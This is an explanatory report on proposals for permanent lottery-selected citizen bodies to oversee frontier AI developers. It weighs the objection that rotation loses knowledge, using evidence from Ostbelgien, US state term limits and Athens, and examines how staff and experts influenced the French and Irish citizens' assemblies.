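# Institutional objections to permanent citizen oversight of AI development

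## Permanent citizen bodies for AI: what has been proposed

A permanent citizen body for AI would be a public institution in which ordinary people, chosen by lottery, help oversee how companies develop the most capable AI systems. The decisions involved include how much risk a new model may carry, which safeguards it needs and what values it should follow. Today the companies that train these systems, known as frontier developers, make most of these decisions themselves, within whatever rules governments impose. Several proposals for a permanent citizen body appeared in 2026.

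Selection by lottery is called sortition. Organisers usually adjust the lottery so that the group resembles the population in age, sex, region and education. They write to a large random sample, perhaps a thousand people, and then hold a second, balanced draw among those who accept. The second draw matters because most people decline. Niessen and Reuchamps (2019) write in *Designing a Permanent Deliberative Citizens' Assembly* that over 90 per cent may refuse. A lottery body therefore resembles the public in the traits the organisers balance for, but less reliably in others, such as interest in politics.

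A citizens' assembly is a group chosen by random selection (sortition) that hears evidence, deliberates with trained facilitators and makes recommendations or decisions. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, had counted almost 600 of them by November 2021, according to DemocracyNext, a group that promotes them. They are usually ad hoc, meaning that an authority convenes one for a single task and dissolves it afterwards. A permanent citizen body continues while its membership rotates, with newly drawn people replacing those whose terms end. Terms are sometimes staggered so that only part of the membership changes at once.

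Because its members change, a permanent citizen body needs a secretariat, a permanent staff that organises meetings, evidence, drafting and follow-up. In the German city of Aachen, the secretariat is an office of the city administration, and its duties include monitoring the independence of the procedure and ensuring continuity, according to *Permanent citizens' assembly in Aachen*.

Some citizen bodies are neither clearly permanent nor clearly ad hoc. Bogotá, for instance, repeats its lottery-based consultations in cycles and combines them with other forms of participation. Mehr Demokratie's *When sortition becomes an institution* explains that such hybrids make a simple global count of permanent bodies difficult.

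### What overseeing AI could mean

"Overseeing AI development" covers at least three jobs. A body could set general limits on risk for all developers, deciding which harms are unacceptable and which safeguards companies must have. It could review whether a particular company kept its safety commitments or how it handled an incident. Or it could advise or rule on whether a particular model should be released to the public, given its test results.

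These jobs differ greatly in the information they require and when they require it. Citizens can debate acceptable risk over months, largely from public evidence, and their answer will stay useful for a while. To judge a model, they would need confidential information before the release date, such as the model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that make the model work), its security measures and its results on tests for dangerous capabilities. Reviewing conduct also requires internal documents, but it can wait. An objection that rules out one of these jobs may hardly apply to another, so it matters which one a proposer has in mind.

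### Three proposals

The University of Edinburgh has made the shortest proposal. On 26 March 2026 it gathered 99 people from government, the health service, finance, academia, civic groups and the wider public for a one-day event on AI policy. They worked in thirteen groups, each of which had to produce three policy actions, and several groups independently asked for a standing citizens' assembly on AI and society. Edinburgh Futures Institute's *Governing the Future* (2026), published that May, formally recommended a lasting, properly resourced process in which the people most affected by AI decisions, including children, help to shape them. The institute's summary, *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI*, directs the recommendation to the UK government.

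The 99 participants in the process that produced the proposal were mostly sector representatives, so no lottery-selected group has endorsed it. The university that wrote the final wording recommends itself as the assembly's institutional partner. It has expertise in running such processes but would also gain from the arrangement.

Kevin Frazier's *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (2026) makes a much more detailed proposal, a People's AI Constitution Council that would exert its influence through government purchasing. Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, is concerned that a small number of private actors now control model constitutions and that no formal democratic process shapes them. In these documents, developers set out the values and rules that guide a model's behaviour. Anthropic, for example, uses one for its Claude models.

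The Council would consist of 100 people from across the United States, serving for two years after a three-month briefing on AI and constitutional methods. Candidate constitutions would come from frontier developers, a few research organisations and members of the public who collect at least 100,000 electronic signatures. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's office for evaluating AI models, would check the candidates for missing parts and undue risks, and would study how models trained under each of them perform. The Council would then select three, without drafting any itself. For the next two years, a developer that wanted federal contracts would have to follow one of the three. Frazier expects few developers to give up the contracts, and expects large firms and nonprofits to prefer models that meet the same standard.

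This Council is only partly a standing overseer, because once its members have chosen, they have little to do unless CAISI concludes that new capabilities have made a constitution inadequate, calls them together and suggests amendments. Frazier also writes of "subsequent Councils", which suggests that all 100 members would leave at once, but the proposal does not specify this.

One Project, an organisation that campaigns for economic democracy, outlines a Global AI Assembly (GAIA) in *How to Make AI Serve the Public*. It would be modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sets and checks standards for nuclear activity. Citizens' assemblies would decide what goals AI should serve, which risks are unacceptable and how to share the wealth. A technical standards body, staffed by experts and answerable to the assemblies, would turn those decisions into enforceable standards. Existing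 governments and institutions would do most of the enforcement, and could use controls on advanced chips, current regulation, lawsuits and conditions on subsidies. One Project also wants the public to hold governing stakes in large AI companies.

GAIA's assemblies would have binding authority over goals but would stay out of day-to-day operations. One Project compares this with the US Congress, which does not approve individual military missions. It is unclear what would be permanent. One Project calls for an organisation to convene the assemblies, which could mean a permanent office that convenes a series of temporary assemblies.

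| Proposal | Size | Term | Task | Staff | Funding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Edinburgh Futures Institute | Unspecified | Unspecified | A continuing role in shaping AI decisions; powers unspecified | University as partner; otherwise unspecified | "Properly resourced"; no sum or source |
| Frazier | 100 | Two years | Select three model constitutions | CAISI supplies training material and analysis; no secretariat specified | Unspecified |
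| One Project | Unspecified | Unspecified | Set goals and red lines | Expert technical body; numbers unspecified | Unspecified |

None of the three proposers names a source of funding for the body itself or asks citizens to judge a particular model. GAIA would set limits, Frazier's Council would choose standards of behaviour, and the Edinburgh assembly could take on almost any task.

### Permanent bodies that already exist

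Because so little is settled about staff and money, the best evidence on both comes from permanent bodies that deal with other subjects. The best documented is in Ostbelgien, the German-speaking part of Belgium, which has about 77,000 inhabitants and a parliament with law-making powers over education, health and other matters. Politicians there were worried about political frustration and declining turnout. In autumn 2017 they tested a panel of twenty randomly chosen citizens on childcare policy, then asked the G1000, a Belgian group that advises on citizen deliberation, to have experts design a permanent body. Parliament passed the resulting decree unanimously on 25 February 2019. Niessen and Reuchamps, who belonged to the expert group, observe that the public had not demanded it.

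The permanent part of the system is a Citizens' Council of 24 people, drawn by lot from former participants in citizens' assemblies. Carnegie UK's *The Ostbelgien Model* (2026) explains that this way, members have experience of the process before they join. The Council picks the topics, words the question, appoints the facilitators, selects the experts and follows up the results. Temporary assemblies of 25 to 50 residents aged sixteen or over do the deliberating, each on one topic. Elected politicians and many other office-holders cannot take part. An assembly aims for consensus but can decide by a four-fifths majority if it doesn't reach one, and those who disagree can attach their reasons. A Permanent Secretary on the parliament's staff does the administrative work. The parliament's head clerk appoints the Secretary, and the Council supervises them.

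Under the 2019 decree, Council members served for 18 months, and a third of them were replaced every six months. Parliament amended the decree about five years later to align the Council's term with the assemblies, Stephan Pesch reported for the regional broadcaster BRF. *The Ostbelgien Model* (Velghe, Bottin and colleagues, 2025), a review by researchers who have followed the scheme from the start, describes a third of the members changing after each assembly.

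The Council could originally convene one to three assemblies a year, but the staff and the Council found it hard to follow up several sets of recommendations at once, and the decree now provides for five per parliamentary term, or about one a year. Members of the public no longer need 100 signatures to suggest a topic, a threshold they had rarely met. At least one topic must now come from the parliament's Bureau, where all the political groups set the parliamentary agenda, although the Council can choose among three suggestions. Velghe and colleagues see some benefit in this because it may involve citizens before parliament acts, but they also want people to monitor how much control parliament gains over the agenda.

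The budget was €90,000 in 2019, a little over one euro per inhabitant. Members received €64 per meeting that year, or double if it ran beyond four hours, plus travel costs. Every year the Permanent Secretary drafts a budget, the Council votes on it, and the Bureau decides whether to approve it. The law guarantees that assemblies will take place, but their funding depends on politicians.

Parliament must respond to an assembly's recommendations but does not have to accept them. The Bureau passes the recommendations to a parliamentary committee, which discusses them in public with the assembly's members and the minister responsible. The committee and the minister then prepare an opinion stating whether and how to carry out each recommendation, with specific reasons for every rejection. The committee defends this opinion before the citizens at a second public session. Within a year of that session,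 it must hold a third to report on progress.

The system is still running. According to *Ausschuss III* of the Parliament of the German-speaking Community, the Parliament received the sixth assembly's recommendations, on emotional skills in schools, on 19 November 2024 and completed the process with a plenary vote on 30 March 2026. A seventh assembly delivered recommendations on ageing on 8 November 2025, and the Parliament held a session on the committees' response on 4 March 2026.

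*Citizens' Dialogue in East Belgium with impact* reports that parliament adopted 41 recommendations from the first four assemblies, in whole or in modified form. That count is generous because it includes recommendations that parliament merely reflected in its decisions. Velghe and colleagues also report that citizens in the early years often proposed things that already existed to some degree. The clearest result may be the ban on smartphones in schools. An assembly proposed a partial ban in 2022, a later group argued for a total one, and the total ban took effect in 2025, according to Carnegie UK.

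Paris adapted the model for a much larger population. Its city council voted in October 2021 to create a similar body, which can also evaluate past policies and choose the theme of the participatory budget (money that residents decide how to spend), according to the Bertelsmann Stiftung. The assembly's 100 members comment on the city's annual budget and choose the subject for a separate citizens' jury. Its first cohort introduced a citizen bill on homelessness, which Good Good Good credits with expanding emergency housing. The power to evaluate past policies is especially relevant to AI because it is the closest these bodies come to reviewing conduct.

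In December 2019 the Brussels regional parliament changed its rules to allow committees of 15 members of parliament and 45 residents drawn by lot. Each committee handles one issue over four meetings, and the plan was for one committee a year. If a topic has 1,000 supporters, the parliament's Bureau must consider it. The procedure is permanent, but the citizens serve for only one topic. Velghe and colleagues doubt whether the Brussels process is as likely to survive the next election as the one in Ostbelgien, where the decree makes the assemblies mandatory. In 2026 South Korea created a permanent national Climate Citizens' Assembly by law, which Mehr Demokratie describes as the first of its kind.

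### The case for permanence

The alternative to a permanent body is to convene a temporary panel whenever a question comes up. The main argument against relying on such panels is that AI keeps changing, and a panel that has answered its question will have disbanded by the time the next generation of models arrives. Frazier's design allows later Councils to keep, amend or replace the constitutions that earlier ones chose. The Edinburgh participants rejected a one-off consultation because they wanted the people most affected by AI decisions to have a continuing role in shaping them.

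A permanent body can also follow up on its earlier recommendations. The Ostbelgien Council does this more than the 2019 decree foresaw, regularly arranging informal meetings with ministers and committee chairs and sending representatives to committee sessions. BRF reported that one speaker in a parliamentary debate on migration predicted that the assembly, and then the Council, would keep the subject from being quietly dropped. Temporary panels can get follow-up too, as the 2017 childcare panel did when a joint session a year later reviewed what had happened to its proposals. But the Council has people whose job is to keep asking even when no meeting has been scheduled.

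Setting up a citizen body from nothing also takes time and work. In Ostbelgien, about twenty months passed between the parliamentary groups' discussion of a lasting scheme in January 2018 and the first Council in September 2019. A permanent body goes through this setup once and afterwards has its staff, rules and access to the population registers in place. However, every new assembly still needs its own draw of members, evidence and facilitators, and the workload in Ostbelgien was heavy enough that parliament reduced the number of assemblies.

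Rotation also allows successive panels to represent smaller groups than a single panel can, as Kalaycı and Micha (2026) show mathematically in *Temporal Panel Selection in Ongoing Citizens' Assemblies*. A panel of *k* members drawn from a population of *n* should include a member of any group of at least *n/k* people with similar characteristics. For a council of 100, that means any such group making up at least 1 per cent of the population. Five successive councils of 100 have 500 seats between them, which lowers the threshold to 0.2 per cent over the whole series. Kalaycı and Micha's method keeps each panel approximately representative, along with the combined membership after each rotation, but its margin of error grows exponentially with the number of panels. If only the combined membership has to be representative, the error stays within a fixed factor.

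The remaining argument is that a body established by law is harder to drop after an election than one that depends on a minister's invitation. One Project makes this point about binding rules on AI, which it expects to outlast changes of government. It adds that members chosen by lottery have no donors to please.

Critics can grant most of this and still object to the design. Their objections come to five:

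1. Rotation removes members at about the time they have learned the subject, while the companies and officials they deal with keep their experts.
2. The staff, facilitators and experts who prepare the members' work, or the funders who pay for it, may steer the body towards their own interests, which is known as capture.
3. Members may not get to see confidential model information, because of trade secrets, security rules or information hazards (risks that arise because true information spreads), and they cannot oversee what they cannot see.
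4. Nobody elected the members and nobody can vote them out, so they may hold power without accountability, that is, without having to explain themselves to people who can impose consequences.
5. Informed deliberation takes months, and by the time the members reach a conclusion the developers may have moved on to a different model with different risks.

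## Rotation and the loss of accumulated knowledge

The objection that rotation costs a body its knowledge has four premises:

1. Overseeing AI companies takes knowledge that builds up over time.
2. The members of the body hold that knowledge.
3. Rotation removes the members before they can pass it on.
4. Nothing else can store the knowledge without moving power to whoever runs the store.

If all four premises are true, a rotating body will either oversee badly or leave the real work to people who were not chosen by lot. Most defenders of citizen bodies would accept that members forget and leave, but they reply that files, staff and experts can preserve what members learned. The argument therefore depends mostly on the premise about power.

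### Two kinds of knowledge

Technical knowledge covers how developers train models, how they test them for dangerous capabilities, and how far to trust the results. Institutional knowledge covers the body's history, including what a company promised, which questions it dodged, and why earlier members accepted one safeguard and rejected another.

Technical knowledge about AI becomes outdated quickly. A member who learned how companies tested their models two years ago needs a new briefing to judge a test today, and so does a member who joined last month. Some general lessons last, for example that a model may pass a test and still be dangerous, but a good briefing can teach those. The technical burden of rotation is therefore roughly the time spent briefing newcomers, which would be about a ninth of each member's service in Frazier's proposed Council.

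Institutional knowledge keeps its value for much longer. A developer's promise to publish a safety evaluation matters more a year later if the evaluation still hasn't appeared. Some of this knowledge is never written down. The minutes of a hearing will record that an executive gave an answer, but someone who was in the room may remember that it didn't address the question.

Accumulated knowledge matters a lot for reviewing a company's conduct but fairly little for setting general limits on risk, where a new panel can start from public evidence and its predecessors' written reasons. Judging a particular model falls somewhere in between. The test results are new each time, but a member who remembers that the company's last results were incomplete will read them with more suspicion.

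Journalists, regulators and campaign groups also hold some of this knowledge, because they remember what companies promise in public. But they don't know what a company told members in a closed session, so a body that works mostly in confidence depends more heavily on its own memory.

### What staggered terms can do

The usual way to limit the loss of knowledge when members rotate out is to stagger their terms, as Ostbelgien's Citizens' Council originally did with its 18-month terms.

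Suppose each member serves a term of length *T*, and the body consists of *k* equal cohorts, one of which is replaced every *T/k*. Just after a replacement, the cohorts' experience ranges from zero to *T(k−1)/k* in steps of *T/k*, so the mean is *T(k−1)/(2k)*. Just before the next replacement, everyone has gained another *T/k*, so the mean is *T(k+1)/(2k)*.

| Term | Cohorts | Mean experience just after a renewal | Mean experience just before one | Longest-serving members just after a renewal |
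| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 18 months | 1 | 0 months | 18 months | 0 months |
| 18 months | 3 | 6 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 24 months | 1 | 0 months | 24 months | 0 months |
| 24 months | 4 | 9 months | 15 months | 18 months |

Members' average time served, measured over the long run, is *T/2* in every case, so staggering removes the low points only by giving up the high points. A body with one big task per term might reasonably prefer to have everyone leave together and schedule the task for late in the term. An overseer that has to respond to incidents can't choose when they happen, and a company could time an awkward release for the week after a complete renewal.

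Staggering also doesn't let anyone remember further back than *T*. If a company makes a promise to the three-cohort body just after a renewal, a third of the people who heard it will have left after six months, two thirds after a year, and all of them after 18 months. Staggering does create overlap, so departing members have sat for months beside people who are staying and can tell them which promises to watch. They may not do so, and the account will lose detail each time someone passes it on.

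Only longer terms raise members' average experience, but they also make it harder to keep a representative group together. *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies* (2025), which covers three assemblies in the United States and 22 in Canada, reports that young people, racial minorities, indigenous people, people with less permanent housing and those with the least education drop out at disproportionately high rates. Replacing them can also weaken random selection. According to *Citizen-informed scenarios to shape energy demand reduction strategies* (2026), organisers of a long-running panel on energy demand, based around Manchester, recruited the original members by sortition but used market-research methods to find seven replacements partway through. A body with five-year terms might therefore retain much more knowledge but be much less representative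 of the public.

Rotation partly makes up for the loss of accumulated knowledge by letting small groups take turns on a panel. Kalaycı and Micha give the example of a population in which one group makes up half, another a quarter, and two more an eighth each. A panel of four should give two seats to the largest group and one to the next, which leaves one seat for the two small groups. If they alternate in that seat, two consecutive panels represent every group. The lottery can still give each person the same overall chance of being picked.

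Their guarantees assume that panels share no members. A staggered body consists of the last few cohorts combined, and Kalaycı and Micha prove no general result for that arrangement. In their four-group example, the alternating seat happens to work because any two consecutive cohorts include both small groups. A designer with real data on age, region and education would have to check whether the same holds.

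### AIRA: a new assembly every two weeks

Rotation is especially hard to defend in the case of the Artificial Intelligence Regulation Authority (AIRA), a nonprofit that Yale students designed in about 2023 to write rules for AI companies worldwide. Its General Assembly would have 1,170 members, six from each of 195 countries. They would meet in person for two weeks, seven hours a day, and ratify a framework by a two-thirds vote. An entirely new cohort would then replace them, and nobody would serve twice. Since the Assembly would convene at irregular intervals, months might pass between cohorts.

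The students considered staggered terms and rejected them, on the ground that full rotation lets every member serve for the same length of time. This is a weak reason. Once a staggered system is running, every member serves a full term, and only the founders need unequal ones. (To start a three-cohort body with 18-month terms, a third of the first members would leave after six months and another third after twelve.)

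The students argue more convincingly that terms should be short because people who had to live abroad for a long time, away from their families, would often drop out, leaving the Assembly less representative and less legitimate. The North American dropout figures support that worry, but it has no bearing on whether terms should overlap. The students could have drawn a stronger reason against overlap from their own scheme, which sets aside the first week for settling in and studying and the second for deliberation. With a new intake every week, half the members would always be studying issues that the other half was ready to vote on.

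The designers also anticipate the complaint that each assembly would be "starting anew". They reply that a week of preparation is enough and that the experts will provide continuity. This is reasonable for technical knowledge, at least on a narrow topic, but by relying on experts for continuity the designers concede that members would lack institutional knowledge. AIRA would choose its experts from nominees of companies, research institutions and universities. The experts could join the discussions and comment on draft legislation, but not vote. A member who wanted to know whether a company had kept last year's promise might have to ask someone that company had nominated.

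Two other parts of the design would preserve some knowledge. Each cohort would start from a written framework, which would preserve earlier decisions but not always the reasons for them. A Governance Committee of 25, nominated for their expertise and confirmed by the Assembly, would audit companies and punish violations, and would presumably keep files on them. But the students want the Committee to keep its distance from the Assembly unless called to testify, and Assembly members a week into their term may not know there is anything to ask about. All four premises hold for AIRA.

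### What happened when legislators had to leave

A larger body of evidence comes from American state legislatures. Between 1990 and 1994, 21 states limited how long a legislator could serve. *The Effects of Term Limits on State Legislatures* (Niemi and Rulison, 2011) reviews the research. At the time of the review, limits remained in force in 15 of those states, most often at eight years. Some chambers changed abruptly. In Michigan, 60 per cent of lower-house members were new in 1998, and 84 per cent of upper-house members were new in 2001.

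Researchers have surveyed legislators and other insiders in states with and without term limits, interviewed lobbyists and staff, and compared pairs of similar states. Niemi and Rulison conclude that limits weaken legislatures, mostly to the benefit of governors and civil servants. Legislators under term limits know less about issues and procedure, and they supervise government agencies less, largely because they lack experience. The laws they pass are not clearly better or worse than those passed by legislators without term limits.

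The most detailed numbers come from California, where voters in 1990 limited members to six years in the Assembly and eight in the Senate. *Adapting to Term Limits* (Cain and Kousser, 2004) compared governors' proposed spending on health care, higher education and business services with what the legislature approved. It matched two budgets from before the limits took effect with two from afterwards, written under similar political and fiscal conditions. Under Democratic governors, the legislature's line-by-line changes fell from 19.5 per cent of final spending in 1980–81 to 8.4 per cent in 2000–01. Under Republican governors, they fell from 14.4 per cent in 1987–88 to 6.8 per cent in 1997–98. Kousser found a similar decline in three other states with limits, while legislatures gained power over the budget in Illinois and New Mexico, which had no limits.

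The legislature also asked agencies for information less often after passing the budget, and ordered fewer and narrower audits. A senator who chaired a committee told interviewers that the agencies know they "can wait us out". Yet Cain and Kousser found that first-term Assembly members in the class of 1996 got their bills passed as often as those in the class of 1986. Committees lost their collective memory because their members and chairs changed too often. This fits the distinction between kinds of knowledge, since newcomers could learn the job but had not heard an agency's earlier excuses.

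The same ballot measure also cut the legislature's spending on its own staff, and the cuts fell hardest on non-partisan experts. *Shifting Power in Sacramento* (Robinson, 2011) reports that the Legislative Analyst's Office, which examines the budget, shrank from 98 people to 43 between 1990 and 1992. California therefore lost its experienced legislators and much of its permanent expertise within a few years, so nobody can say precisely how much of the damage each loss did.

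Term limits may shift power from legislators to their staff. Carey, Niemi and Powell surveyed nearly 3,000 legislators in all fifty states for *Term Limits in State Legislatures* and found power moving from majority party leaders to governors and only "possibly" to staff. They collected their data when the limits were just beginning to take effect. Robinson later interviewed 18 senior staff members in California, 17 of whom had worked there since before 1996, and ran a survey that drew 23 replies. One committee consultant claimed to write most of the legislation that came through the office. Robinson concluded that limits had made staff potentially more powerful but less competent. The sample was small and the staff were describing their own importance, so this is weak evidence that they gained power.

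The evidence on whether legislative turnover helps lobbyists is mixed. Michigan Public's *Research on term limits shows lobbyists, special interests win* (2017) reported on a book, based on 13 years of research in that state, which concluded that lobbyists and special interests benefit from term limits. But Strickland and Crosson (2022), in *K Street on main*, found that turnover hurts well-connected lobbyists in at least one respect. They used official lists from 1986 to 2013 to map which interest groups in each state shared a lobbyist. Sharing became more common as turnover declined, and it was less common where turnover was high or term limits applied. In a state with 100 client groups and 248 links between them, a rise in turnover of about ten percentage points would remove some 23 links. Their explanation is that clients pay these lobbyists for their friendships with legislators, which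 end when the legislators leave.

Strickland and Crosson measured how lobbyists' business is organised, not who wins. Niemi and Rulison describe how lobbyists can lose old friends and at the same time become more useful as teachers to new legislators, who are rather suspicious of them. For a citizen body, the teaching is more worrying, because the AI companies know far more about their own models than anyone else does.

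In some ways, the comparison with term-limited legislators understates the problem for a body chosen by lottery. Its members would serve for 18 months rather than eight years, and most would never have questioned an official. Term-limited legislators are still professionals. Carey, Niemi and colleagues found in *The effects of term limits on state legislatures* that limits had virtually no effect on the types of people elected. A company would also have a much shorter wait for its overseer to be replaced than a Californian agency had.

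In other ways, the comparison exaggerates the problem. One Assembly chair blamed the decline in oversight on colleagues who were busy passing bills to make their mark or win something for their districts. Lottery members have no district to please and no next office to run for, and a body created to oversee AI companies would not also have to pass budgets or school bills. Its secretariat need not shrink when its members leave, either. The comparison holds best for the incentive to wait until members leave, which depends only on companies knowing when that will happen.

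### How Athens managed with one-year terms

The Council of 500 in ancient Athens rotated faster than any American legislature and worked for generations. It prepared business for the citizen assembly and supervised officials. Each of ten tribes supplied fifty members, chosen by lot for one year, and nobody could serve more than twice in a lifetime. Under the formula for staggered terms, this is the worst arrangement, because all the terms began together and average experience was close to zero at the start of each year.

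The *Constitution of the Athenians*, a treatise from Aristotle's school, describes several things that made up for the knowledge lost through rotation. The outgoing Council examined its replacements, although this was a check on their fitness and not a briefing. A secretary kept the decrees and attended the meetings. The secretary also changed every year, but a public slave looked after records such as the tablets of state leases, and could stay while the officials came and went. Rotation did not apply to military commands, which needed experienced people. Athenians filled them by election and could re-elect the same general year after year.

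That last arrangement bears on the premise about power, because Athens left part of its institutional knowledge to people who had no political rights and would have found it hard to turn what they knew into authority over the Council. No modern institution could or should copy this, but it suggests that members lose power to the people who keep an institution's knowledge only if those people are in a position to use it.

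Athenians could also learn about the Council's work from former members. With 500 seats a year and a limit of two terms, between 7,500 and 15,000 men would have served over thirty years, in a city with perhaps 30,000 adult male citizens. A newcomer could ask an uncle or a neighbour how the job was done. Ostbelgien, with one assembly of up to 50 people a year, might produce 1,500 former participants over the same period among 77,000 residents, a smaller group but still a useful one. Frazier's Council would produce the same number in a country of more than 330 million, and hardly any new member would have met one. A national AI body would therefore have to set up a way to pass on the knowledge that Athenians could get from people they knew because their city was small.

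### Archives, handovers and former members

The American evidence seems to support the premise about power most strongly where institutional memory is held by people with their own interests, such as a governor's agencies or, in AIRA's case, experts nominated by companies. Members should lose less power if they can search, question and correct the store of knowledge themselves. Several such stores are available, but none is sufficient alone.

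An archive is the cheapest way to preserve what earlier cohorts learned, but nobody has to read it. Michigan's legislature receives audits, testimony and regular reports from state departments, yet the Citizens Research Council of Michigan's *Strengthening Michigan's structure for legislative oversight* notes that it often pays them little attention and fails to check whether agencies have corrected their shortcomings. Strict term limits also make it harder for members to understand what their predecessors intended. A citizen body could keep a list of every commitment a developer had made to it and every question still unanswered, and require each new cohort to go through the list with the company at one of its first meetings. The company would then gain little by waiting for members to rotate off, because the next cohort would raise the same questions.

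Written rules can partly make up for the knowledge lost through rotation. Legislatures under term limits pass statutes that leave agencies less discretion, according to *Constraining Bureaucrats Today Knowing You'll Be Gone Tomorrow*, because most members know they won't be around to monitor the results. A citizen body could likewise insist on specific, dated commitments instead of general assurances. This suits promises about conduct, such as reporting an incident within a set number of days, better than technical requirements, since a precise rule about how to test a model may be obsolete before the people who wrote it have left.

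Handover periods pass on knowledge that isn't written down. Some states with term limits choose chamber leaders up to a year before they take over and train new members for longer, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Report chronicles downside of term limits* (2006). Niemi and Rulison think such measures have helped somewhat. Training alone has a poor record. Cain and Kousser found that California's formal programme made no difference to how many bills new members got passed, though passing bills is a different skill from questioning an agency.

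New members of a citizen body could attend without a vote for some months before replacing those who are leaving. Unlike staggering, this raises members' average experience. If everyone in the body with three cohorts and 18-month terms first observed for three months, the average would range from 9 to 15 months instead of 6 to 12. But each person would then serve for 21 months, which would bring back some of the dropout problem of longer terms.

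Former members are the remaining store of institutional knowledge, and the most promising one, because they were present for the discussions. Ostbelgien already draws its Council from them. However, a panel chosen this way may not represent the population. Kalaycı and Micha examine what happens when organisers pick a representative panel and then pick a smaller one from within it. They find that the second panel still represents the population approximately if the larger size is a multiple of the smaller, but otherwise can fail to, even when each step looks fair. In their example, nine people stand at points on a line, and the organisers choose four of them and then three of the four. Three of the nine share one position, which should entitle them to a seat, but they don't get one. The nearest panel member is only one step away, so the failure is mild here, but in a real population the unrepresented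 third might not have a member so close to their position.

Former members may also differ from other citizens because they have served. They know the subject and the staff, and a standing council of them without term limits would gradually become the kind of experienced insider group that rotation is meant to prevent. It is safer to give former members no seat but let current members call any of them as a witness, to describe what a company told an earlier cohort and how convincing it sounded at the time. For closed sessions, this would work only if confidentiality rules let former members talk to their successors.

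## Influence of the secretariat, facilitators and experts

The secretariat stays when members rotate out. A secretary who serves for eight years in a body with 18-month terms will work with more than five sets of members. By then the secretary will know which companies answer letters promptly, what the last budget paid for, and how to word a question so that thirty strangers can work through it in four weekends. Members need this knowledge, and critics worry that depending on staff for it gives them control.

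Members are part-time and new to the subject, so other people must prepare their work. Those people choose what to ask, whom to hear and how to word the result, and their choices affect what the members conclude. If members cannot see the choices, or cannot reverse them, the conclusions partly belong to the people who prepared the work. The dispute is over whether members notice the choices and can undo them, which varies a good deal between institutions.

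### Help and capture

Capture from within happens when the body's own staff, facilitators and expert advisers steer it away from its mandate. They can do this in good faith. A secretary who sincerely thinks a pause in AI development is a silly idea, and so never invites anyone who supports one, steers the members just as a corrupt secretary would.

Ordinary help from staff also changes what members conclude. Suppose members want companies to disclose when something goes wrong, and a lawyer turns this into a clause with a deadline and a definition of an incident that leaves out near misses. The lawyer has helped the members if they understand this omission and keep the definition anyway, but has made a decision that was theirs to make if nobody tells them about it. A reasonable test is therefore whether members would accept the staff's choice if they understood it and knew the alternatives.

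Vandamme (2023), in *Citizens' assemblies and accountability*, lists reasons why an assembly might end up far from public opinion. Some are innocent, such as members learning that a common belief is false, but others involve a slanted question or a one-sided panel of experts. The recommendation can look the same in either case, so the useful evidence comes from people who watched the process.

### From the question to the follow-up

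Researchers have closely observed two national assemblies, one in France and one in Ireland. From October 2019 to June 2020, the 150 members of the French Citizens' Convention for Climate, chosen by lot, considered how to cut the country's emissions by at least 40 per cent from 1990 levels by 2030. *"Co-construction" in deliberative democracy* (Giraudet, Apouey and colleagues, 2022) draws on the work of a team of 30 social scientists who sat in on the sessions and surveyed the members. *Citizens' Assemblies for Referendums and Constitutional Reforms* (Courant, 2021) draws on 48 days of observation in Ireland and interviews with 44 people, 24 of them citizen members. Neither study could compare its assembly with another that had the same task but different staff, so neither can show how far a different secretariat would have changed the result.

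The French prime minister's letter set the goal of the Citizens' Convention for Climate, and a governance committee set the agenda. The prime minister picked the committee's two co-chairs, who picked most of the other members; two seats rotated among the citizens. The committee divided the work into housing, transport, food, consumption and production, all of which concern the demand for energy. The convention largely left out the supply of energy, including the future of nuclear power. In Ireland, the Constitutional Convention of 2012–14 chose two of its ten topics, but parliament set all five for the Citizens' Assembly that followed.

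**Briefing material and witnesses.** The French committee mostly chose the speakers at its own discretion and did not always explain its criteria. Members sometimes asked for particular experts without success. When several experts spoke on a topic, they spoke in turn and could not challenge each other's evidence. Courant adds that some spoke for 50 minutes and others for five. These choices probably mattered, because 92 per cent of the 65 members who answered a survey at the last session named the invited experts among their most important sources, and about 72 per cent named the documents the organisers had supplied.

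Irish organisers restricted experts more tightly. According to Missions Publiques' *The Irish Citizens' Assembly, an example to follow?*, experts could speak only at public hearings, for 20 minutes each, and then took questions. Courant nevertheless found that lectures often overran, leaving members less time for their own discussions.

French facilitators tried to avoid conflict and preferred consensus to interim votes, which can keep meetings pleasant but hide how many people disagree. Chairs also differ in how much argument they allow. Courant contrasts Tom Arnold, who came from a charity and gave members of the Irish Convention considerable freedom, with Mary Laffoy, a Supreme Court judge who ran the later Assembly more strictly. Saintraint (2026) reports in *Gatekeepers or Guardians?* that some observers worry Irish chairs shape outcomes through the experts they select, but this remains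 an allegation, with no example of a changed result.

**Drafting.** The French president had promised to pass the proposals on "without filter" if members produced bills that were ready to use. Six legal experts therefore rewrote members' ideas as law between sessions, and 19 technical advisers assessed them. The final report ran to 460 pages. At the last session, 63 members told the researchers what each group of helpers had done:

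| What the helpers did | Facilitators | Legal and technical advisers | Invited experts | Governance committee |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Helped clarify members' intentions | 52 | 42 | 48 | 33 |
| Respected those intentions in the wording | 52 | 38 | 22 | 28 |
| Took a direct part in forming the intentions | 21 | 20 | 13 | 5 |
| Proposed measures members hadn't thought of | 10 | 16 | 27 | 7 |

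Giraudet and colleagues conclude that the helpers had only a limited role in proposing new measures. That seems a little generous, since 27 of 63 members credited invited experts with doing so. But lay people consult experts partly to hear ideas they wouldn't have had. The observers thought that the measures on buildings and farm policy strongly reflected expert opinion, while those on speed limits and the food industry departed from what most experts had suggested. They also saw advisers push for some measures and dismiss others. Facilitators sometimes stepped in to protect the members' view, but not every time.

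The survey measured what members believed about the secretariat, facilitators and experts, not how much influence they had. Fewer than half of the members answered, and people who have been steered skilfully will not report it.

The French organisers grouped 150 measures into 44 blocks, so members who disliked one measure had to accept it or reject its whole block. Members learned the rules only a few hours before voting began, and many objected. They approved 43 of the 44 blocks, most by 85 per cent or more. Giraudet and colleagues believe that voting by block contributed to these margins. This is plausible, but members also trusted each other's work, giving the other groups an average of 7.8 out of 10. Members did not also vote on each measure separately, so the size of the effect is unknown.

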